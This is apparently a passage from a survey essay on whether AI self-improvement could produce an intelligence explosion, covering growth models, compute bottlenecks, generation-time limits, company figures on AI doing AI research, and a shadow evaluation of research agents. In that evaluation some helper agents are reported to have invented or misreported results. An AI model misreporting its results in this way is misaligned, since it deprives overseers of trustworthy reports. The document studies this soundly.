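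Models that include other industries produce explosive growth more easily. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Software research therefore need not pass the λ > β test on its own, because progress in one sector can make up for diminishing returns in another. The result depends on extrapolating recent trends into conditions nobody has observed.

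The measure of progress is itself in doubt. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what researchers count as software progress may come from better training data, and much of the rest from a handful of changes to algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. If so, past gains in efficiency overstate how often researchers find new ideas, and those gains may not continue when computing power stops growing.

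*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post, argues that people who study AI may have relied too much on Jones's equation. The evidence for β comes partly from products that need ever more research to keep improving. But entrepreneurs may drop a product once it becomes hard to improve and start on a new one with more room for progress. Research on each product would then get harder even if research as a whole did not.

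Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, another forum post, argues that these are unlikely to settle much soon. As long as AI systems can't do the whole job of AI research, experiments will find diminishing returns to using more of them, even if a fully capable system would set off an intelligence explosion.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

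The model so far treats labour as the only input that matters. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and software improvements alone do not provide more chips.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose that labour and computing power start at one unit each and matter equally, and that labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, but it would not fully double even if labour grew a millionfold.

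Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion with fixed computing power. In the notation used here:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × (labour's share in research) > β |
| σ below 1 | β below zero |

The last condition would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, their model practically rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

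They tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages over this period. If firms responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion if λ is greater than β.

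Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ on the assumption that research depends on experiments nearly as large as the most advanced training runs. Such experiments get more expensive as models grow, even when each unit of computing gets cheaper. The estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

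The second estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every firm and year, based on a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a firm could run constant. When the analysis holds training computing fixed, research computing can't vary either, so the estimate reflects only how the number of employees changed with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make this result badly wrong.

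The first estimate has problems too. It uses the same one-third rule, counts all staff instead of only researchers, and relies on wages estimated partly from job advertisements. Both estimates also come from a period when AI did almost none of the research. Whitfill later agreed that σ might change as the industry grows. If it fell below 1, an explosion could begin and then die out.

The dispute therefore depends on what experiments researchers need. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, identifies the main question as whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. He explains that a software explosion is much harder if the most important ideas only show their value at great scale. If small experiments are good enough, AI systems doing the research could run many of them on existing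 chips. Better researchers might also learn to predict large-scale results from smaller tests, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's versions includes this gain.

Evidence from other industries gives some support to the sceptics. Epoch AI has argued that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to substitute for one another, and that this should inform expectations about AI research, though it said it knew of no good estimate for AI itself. Davidson replies to this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

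Even a σ below 1 would limit only the software loop. AI that helped to design and build chips would increase computing power as well as labour. This could sustain growth for longer, but each round of improvement would take more time because it depends on factories and supply chains.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Some parts of research may be impossible to speed up, however many researchers or chips are available. Suppose developing a new AI system takes nine months of design and programming, then a one-month training run that nobody can shorten. Even if AI does the nine months' work instantly, development still takes one month, so it is only ten times faster, the same limit Thorstad described for algorithms.

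The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If p is 0.9, the whole process becomes 5.3 times faster when s is 10 and 9.2 times faster when s is 100, and it can never become more than 10 times faster. If p is 0.99, that limit rises to 100 times. A small error in estimating the share that AI cannot speed up therefore changes the conclusion a great deal.

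The share of time spent on training can also change. Eth and Davidson name two main obstacles to a software explosion, fixed computing power and the months needed to train each new system, but they think there are plausible ways around both. For example, more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. In the ten-month example, cutting the training run from a month to a week would raise the limit on the speedup from ten times to more than forty.

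Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, identifies a further restriction that the standard equation leaves out. Although λ allows for some duplication, the equation still implies that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so with enough researchers progress could be arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a factory's improvement team, the factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, usually several times over.

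He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort anyone can use at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. There are three possibilities:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results stand.
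- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

The ceiling weakens the historical case for an explosion. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than the difficulty of organising them, so we can learn little from the data about what happens when researchers become abundant. Slow growth in software efficiency would still be evidence against an explosion, but fast growth is no longer enough to show that one would occur.

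AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but he notes that the number would still have a limit, even if a very high one. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems might develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and developers could eventually build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams. AI teams are currently less varied than human ones because copies of one model tend to share its biases.

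Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

### Solomonoff's model

The idea that efficiency creates more researchers is older than the economic models. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, used it in a paper on the future of AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a society that spends a constant sum each year on machines able to do computer science. He used two equations:

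dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including people and machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, the community grows as society buys more machines, and grows faster as they become cheaper. In the second, the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set a so that the original human community would halve the cost of computing every four years.

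Combining the two gives:

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes growth hyperbolic for any positive level of spending. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity after 4.62 years. It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

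He applied the middle case to dates and prices. He guessed that in 1985 hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to 100 million dollars, and spending ten million a year would then lead to the infinity point in about 11 years. He did not expect actual infinity, since in science such results usually show that the equations no longer hold, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the century's other major inventions within one year.

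Solomonoff's equations do not allow for ideas getting harder to find. In Jones's terms, they set β to zero and λ to 1. This is too optimistic, because doubling chip capacity has taken more and more research effort, although a moderate β would delay the infinity point without removing it. Solomonoff was even more optimistic in an afterthought, suggesting that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share information much better than human scientists can. Trammell's argument about coordination is a reason to doubt this at large scales.

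Hutter presents a simpler form of the idea, borrowed from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which matches Chalmers's speed explosion. He points out that Moore's law would then imply its own end, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

### Ord's theorem on generation times

In Hutter's simplified version, each round of improvement takes half as long as the last. Ord's paper, published in August 2026, shows how much the models' results depend on this assumption. Most of the models above treat improvement as continuous, so that even the smallest gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to finish an improvement before the improved system can help with the next one. The time one round takes is called the generation time.

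If the generation time has a lower limit, ability can't become infinite by any fixed date. Only a finite number of rounds fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount. Ord turns this observation into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in ability. Ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

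1. The sum of all the generation times is finite.
2. The sum of all the gains is infinite.

Ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The lengths of the rounds of self-improvement must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period, and the gains from those rounds must add up without limit, so that ability passes every level. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date, however large the gain per round. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, so that their total length is finite, even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough.

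Take a system whose first generation lasts 24 months, the next 12, the next 6, and so on, and whose ability doubles each time. The generation times add up to 48 months, and the gains add up to infinity, so the curve reaches infinity at month 48. Now suppose that no generation can take less than 3 months:

| Month | Ability with no minimum | Ability with a 3-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
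| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |
| 63 | – | 1,024 |

The two systems are identical until month 45. After that, the limited one grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year. It never becomes infinite, but it passes a thousand times its starting level only fifteen months after the other system becomes infinite.

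The growth rate can keep rising even if the generation time is fixed. In the earlier r = 2 model, ability reached infinity at month 18. If improvements take effect only once every three months, the same equation gives an ability of about 4.5 at month 18. Ability then passes a thousand at month 30 and five billion at month 36. Ord calls this growth super-exponential but not singular, because its rate keeps rising but the curve never becomes vertical.

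This changes what the condition λ > β implies. With a fixed generation time, the condition still separates growth that accelerates beyond exponential from growth that does not. In a continuous model, it also guarantees that growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model with separate rounds, that requires generation times to shrink towards zero as well. Even without discrete rounds, accelerating growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. For example, if dA/dt is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he preferred this form because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain.

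### Realistic generation times

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Different parts of AI development run at different speeds. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and changing the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds. A system that kept rewriting this software might improve quickly for a while, but Ord expects the gains to run out if the model itself stays the same.

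He therefore considers it plausible that AI will develop in four stages. At first, human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards the limit set by how fast machines can operate, and the growth rate rises. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches some ceiling. Growth is super-exponential only in the second stage, though that could be the stage people find hardest to keep up with.

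This picture assumes that each round improves ability by a constant factor, which diminishing returns could prevent. Ord does not estimate the minimum generation time or how long the second stage might last. His theorem is strong evidence against a literal infinity but no reason to expect slow progress.

Measured growth rates alone cannot establish whether an AI system's ability would become infinite. If ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, ability would never become infinite. The economists' standard equation, applied to the same three months, would predict infinite ability at some date. Nor does a period of slow growth rule out faster growth later. Ord accepts that measured returns above or below the threshold are some evidence about an explosion, but he thinks researchers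 should also track how those returns are changing and how far generation times can fall.

He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes them, especially for the main stages of training. These figures would be easier to interpret than a score for intelligence, but prediction would still be difficult. Close to the threshold, a small difference in returns can determine whether growth accelerates or fades, and current measurements are much too rough to detect that difference.

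## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outside researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do research alone. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The figures concern three quantities that people often confuse: the share of research work that AI does, how much this speeds up research, and whether faster research speeds up the next round, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

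A large speed-up in research does not necessarily lead to further speed-ups. If AI did nine-tenths of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times faster, but it would stay at that speed unless newer models could also help with the remaining tenth.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it released a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

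Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It found no work at AL5. Claude either collaborated with people or led in more than 90 percent of the work. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't check the ratings without access to those records. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they might overrate the contribution of models like themselves. The percentage also depends on what counts as work. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and some of what they did may have been work that nobody would have paid a person to do, which would raise AI's share without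 saving anyone time.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic's staff now delegate much larger tasks than at the start of the year, but the index does not measure speed. Ghaffary also reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could at least let someone else check the ratings.

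Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave earlier figures in June 2026. Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's engineers accepted into shared projects, and the number of lines accepted per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a program can be long without being useful, and The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain was unclear.

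OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction. The claim describes the kind of task AI can do, but doesn't give the share of OpenAI's research that AI does or the resulting speed-up.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the growth could have been from 0.1 percent to 10 percent or from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. In the same month, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues,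 2026) points out that OpenAI left this contribution out of the model's 81-page system card, the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks.

### How much faster research goes

Most estimates of the speed-up come from asking people how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main ones. Anthropic's staff reported being roughly four times as productive with Claude, according to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

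Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. People may compare the time a task took with how long they imagine it would have taken without AI, and they may count tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In 2025, a METR study of experienced open-source developers found that AI reduced their productivity. AI has improved much since then, so the later gains could be real, but the difference between the results is a reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

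Even an accurate survey of staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs computing power. Epoch AI once estimated that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing the most advanced models. If labour contributes a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6. A higher elasticity would make the gain larger.

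The same problem occurs within the labour itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, so an eightfold increase in code can't produce an eightfold increase in finished work unless review speeds up too.

These figures support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but they don't reliably measure the size of the effect. Researchers can't infer it from the general rise in AI capabilities either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many standard tests of AI systems, called benchmarks, into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training has come with a rise of about 15 points. That computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, and a common estimate is that algorithms have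 become three times as efficient each year. Fourfold growth in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency multiply to a twelvefold increase a year, which corresponds to about 16 points.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more than a year earlier, in February 2025. Growth at that rate can be explained without a feedback loop. AI may have contributed to the gain in efficiency, so a loop can't be ruled out, but a steadily rising score is weak evidence for one.

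### Tests with a score

To learn what AI systems can do without human help, researchers often give them tasks that a computer can score. In CORE-Bench, a system must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete tasks that take people that long. This was also near the limit of what METR could measure without adding harder tasks.

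Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. This is evidence of fast progress, but it also makes that progress hard to measure, because a test can't show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down once every new system gets nearly full marks.

Agents have beaten people at several research tasks. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents worked in parallel to find ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The Next Web reports that they closed 97 percent of the gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. In other experiments, agents trained a small language model faster than the best human attempts, or improved the tools of a system that runs experiments automatically. The results in companies' own system cards are more mixed. According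 to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, the models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but still fail most complex debugging problems.

All of these tasks suit repeated trial and error, which machines can do very quickly: they make a change, check the score and keep the change if the score improves. A researcher also has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. Anthropic has tested part of this by comparing Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from about 50 percent for the models of 2025. However, good individual choices do not necessarily produce a good project.

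### Tests on open research questions

Some developers have tested AI systems on whole research projects by submitting the systems' papers to conferences. In 2025, a paper by AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Another company, Intology, reported that a larger conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues think such results show little, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Another committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

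Kirgis and colleagues therefore designed a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good unpublished paper. The paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the "personas", or characters, that language models take on, and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when data in a table differ from the data a model can handle reliably. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, its own computer and full access to the web. It could ask other AI systems to review its drafts.

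The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. One agent produced a minor result that interested the experts.

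Both agents' papers nevertheless failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. The reviewers criticised the choice of data, the weak experiments, conclusions that did not follow and writing they could hardly understand. Kirgis and colleagues studied the records of the agents' work and identified five causes:

- **Poor judgement about the standard required.** The agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.
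- **Little creativity after a setback.** When an AI reviewer found a serious flaw, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on tables rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no solution existed.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their money for the model unspent.
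- **Forgotten instructions.** One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both exceeded the page limit.

The agents did not try to hide their failures, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some helper agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught every case that Kirgis and colleagues found. AI reviewers also raised many of the human experts' objections and repeatedly rejected the drafts. A reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents. But since both papers were bad, the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

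Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own agent software, which did little better. It found more realistic data but used up its budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one company's model or the software around it.

The evidence is still limited. Kirgis and colleagues studied two questions in five runs, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team couldn't properly test Anthropic's best system, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The team discloses that several of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published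 most of the material so that others could check their judgement, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that the tested agents could replace AI researchers, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. AI can speed up projects that people still direct, and a loop of that kind might be enough for accelerating growth. It is also unclear how much of AI's progress depends on open questions like these two. Agents already have many of the necessary skills if most progress comes from making training cheaper, filtering data and trying many small changes, but their engineering will help much less if progress depends on rare new ideas.

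### Whether progress feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They ask whether AI could keep AI progress accelerating by itself if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. **The return to research:** the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent. This is the λ/β of the economists' models.
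2. **The effect of capability on research:** how much more research effort a laboratory gets from a more capable AI system.
3. **The effect of efficiency on capability:** how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are more efficient.

In the simpler models, where AI does all the research, the last two numbers multiply to 1, so only λ/β matters. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how useful AI is to researchers while people still do part of the work.

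They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of training computing rises by 1, assuming that more efficient algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing. The loop then sustains itself if the remaining number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than that.

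Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each ECI point has raised productivity since February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The ECI score of Claude models has risen by 16 points since then. If staff are now four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 percent, which is below the threshold. To reach it, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

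The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and replacing their central one while leaving everything else unchanged gives these results:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18 percent |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 13 percent |
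| 10 times | 7 percent |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the threshold rises again if research effort has also grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of computing used by coding agents suggests that it may have.

The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high, because it treats a rise in staff productivity as an equal rise in research effort. If labour contributes only a third of the effort, the gain falls to about 3 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

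A more serious problem is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year, when what matters now is the effect of the latest point. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the next eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those later points would have added about 19 percent, which is more than 15 percent. Nobody has shown that the gains arrived this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been increasing.

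They therefore think the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's contributors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their evidence suggests that AI speeds up AI research and that the feedback probably remained below the threshold on average in the period they studied, but it is too imprecise to show how close the threshold is.

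### Limits on a stronger loop

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be short. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used to train a model. If AI improves only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, because the other still needs as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It can also end when a process reaches its limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can improve only twofold.

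Better algorithms may also need more hardware before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones. In their extreme example, better algorithms raise capability only until they match the available computing power, and capability then stays the same until someone adds chips. They also offer a less pessimistic explanation, which is that researchers may have developed methods for large models because computing power was growing, and might find different methods if that growth stopped.

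The economic loop already operates within AI companies, which can buy more chips as their income grows. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still provide most of the money they spend, so the loop depends heavily on what investors expect. AI has had much less effect on the rest of the economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

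AI progress might also accelerate only in certain fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A system could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at work that is hard to judge. Such a system would be too specialised to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Narrow progress might still lead to broad capabilities if, for instance, a system looking for better algorithms discovered how to make models learn new skills from very few examples.

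In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that present systems are close to this kind of progress. He accepts that some AI systems have improved some of their own components. AlphaEvolve, for example, has found better algorithms for training the language model it runs on. But he compares these advances to research on the origin of life, in which chemists have made many of the components of a cell but have not got them to work together as a living cell. He argues that improving components under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself. He also asks what score could have guided a machine from Newton's physics to Einstein's.

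The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed fit his argument, since their agents did separate steps well but couldn't carry a project through. His analogy is weaker as an argument against any acceleration, because an AI system that needs human direction can still make research much faster, whereas a cell that needs a chemist to keep it going has failed as a living thing. His argument is also about what present systems have demonstrated, so it can't establish how soon better ones will appear.

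In June, Anthropic set out three possible futures for AI, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls because growth levels off or energy and chips run short. In the second, people keep choosing the direction while AI multiplies what they can do, so that a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI takes over the whole process of improving itself. Anthropic places itself on the second path and considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, though growth that eventually levels off may show no sign of flattening for years.

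### Forecasts and missing measurements

Experts disagree, and their forecasts concern different events. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing, which combines training computing with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. Neither event would amount to an intelligence explosion, and a successor need not be much better than the system that built it. Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before the experiments. The median chance they gave of at least a "weak accept" was 30 percent, which fits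 the poor results, but nine of the eleven who answered another question expected, wrongly, that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Such forecasts record informed opinion and don't measure the strength of the feedback loop.

The companies could supply much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could disclose most of this without revealing how its models work. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show how far one can replace the other. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,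 twice the computing power, or both.

They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A laboratory could assign models with different ECI scores to similar research teams and compare what each team achieves. It would then not have to infer the value of an ECI point from its staff's beliefs about their own productivity.

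## The objection that the hypothesis leaves out the human side

Superintelligence is defined by comparing machines with people, yet nearly all the models and measurements of self-improvement cover only the machines. Kyle Munkittrick raised this objection in Discover in 2011, after an essay against the singularity by the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross had started a quarrel. He wrote that both believers and sceptics had missed "the human beings".

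Put precisely, the objection is that nobody can tell from the growth of machine intelligence alone whether superintelligence will arise, or what will follow if it does. Critics give four different reasons:

- Human ability may fall while machine ability rises.
- People may lower the standard by which they call a machine intelligent.
- Machines may gain authority because people hand it over, whether or not the machines are intelligent enough to use it well.
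- Intelligence may belong to a whole civilisation, so that no single machine could set off an explosion by improving itself.

Only the claim about civilisation contradicts the singularity hypothesis. Someone can accept the other three and still expect an intelligence explosion, but those three are reasons to think that much of what people fear from an explosion could happen without one. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technological change works, and only secondarily about the machines. That seems right here, since two people could agree about every benchmark result and still disagree about all four claims.

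### Falling human ability

Piero Scaruffi (2018), in *What is the Opposite of the Singularity?*, worries more about people becoming less intelligent than about machines becoming more intelligent. In Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation. Scaruffi points out that a machine could pass either because it had reached the human level or because people had sunk to the machine's.

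Scaruffi thinks tools lower human ability by removing practice. Someone who always follows a phone's directions doesn't build up "cognitive maps", which the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 to explain how animals find their way around. Scaruffi suspects that other kinds of thinking depend on these maps, in which case they would suffer too. He also describes how a fast-food chain or a bank first reduces a job to fixed rules, so that it takes little skill and the worker becomes easy to replace with a machine.

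Scaruffi's evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as speakers who can't give a talk when their slides fail. One of his own examples counts against him because it shows that losing a skill is different from losing intelligence. People who learned to write lost some of their ability to remember but could store and spread far more knowledge, and he accepts that literate people are no less intelligent than illiterate ones. His claim that machines have mainly become faster and cheaper is also hard to defend now that AI agents can plan and run hundreds of experiments.

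Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025), who study AI in industry, offer a more recent version of this objection. *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?* plots rising machine ability, changing human ability and the difficulty of the world's problems on the same graph. In one version of the graph, people keep control of AI by restricting it. Human ability then rises very slowly, but people and restricted machines together may not keep up with the problems. In the other version, autonomous AI grows into a collective superintelligence that can handle every problem, while human ability declines because people have handed over all the thinking.

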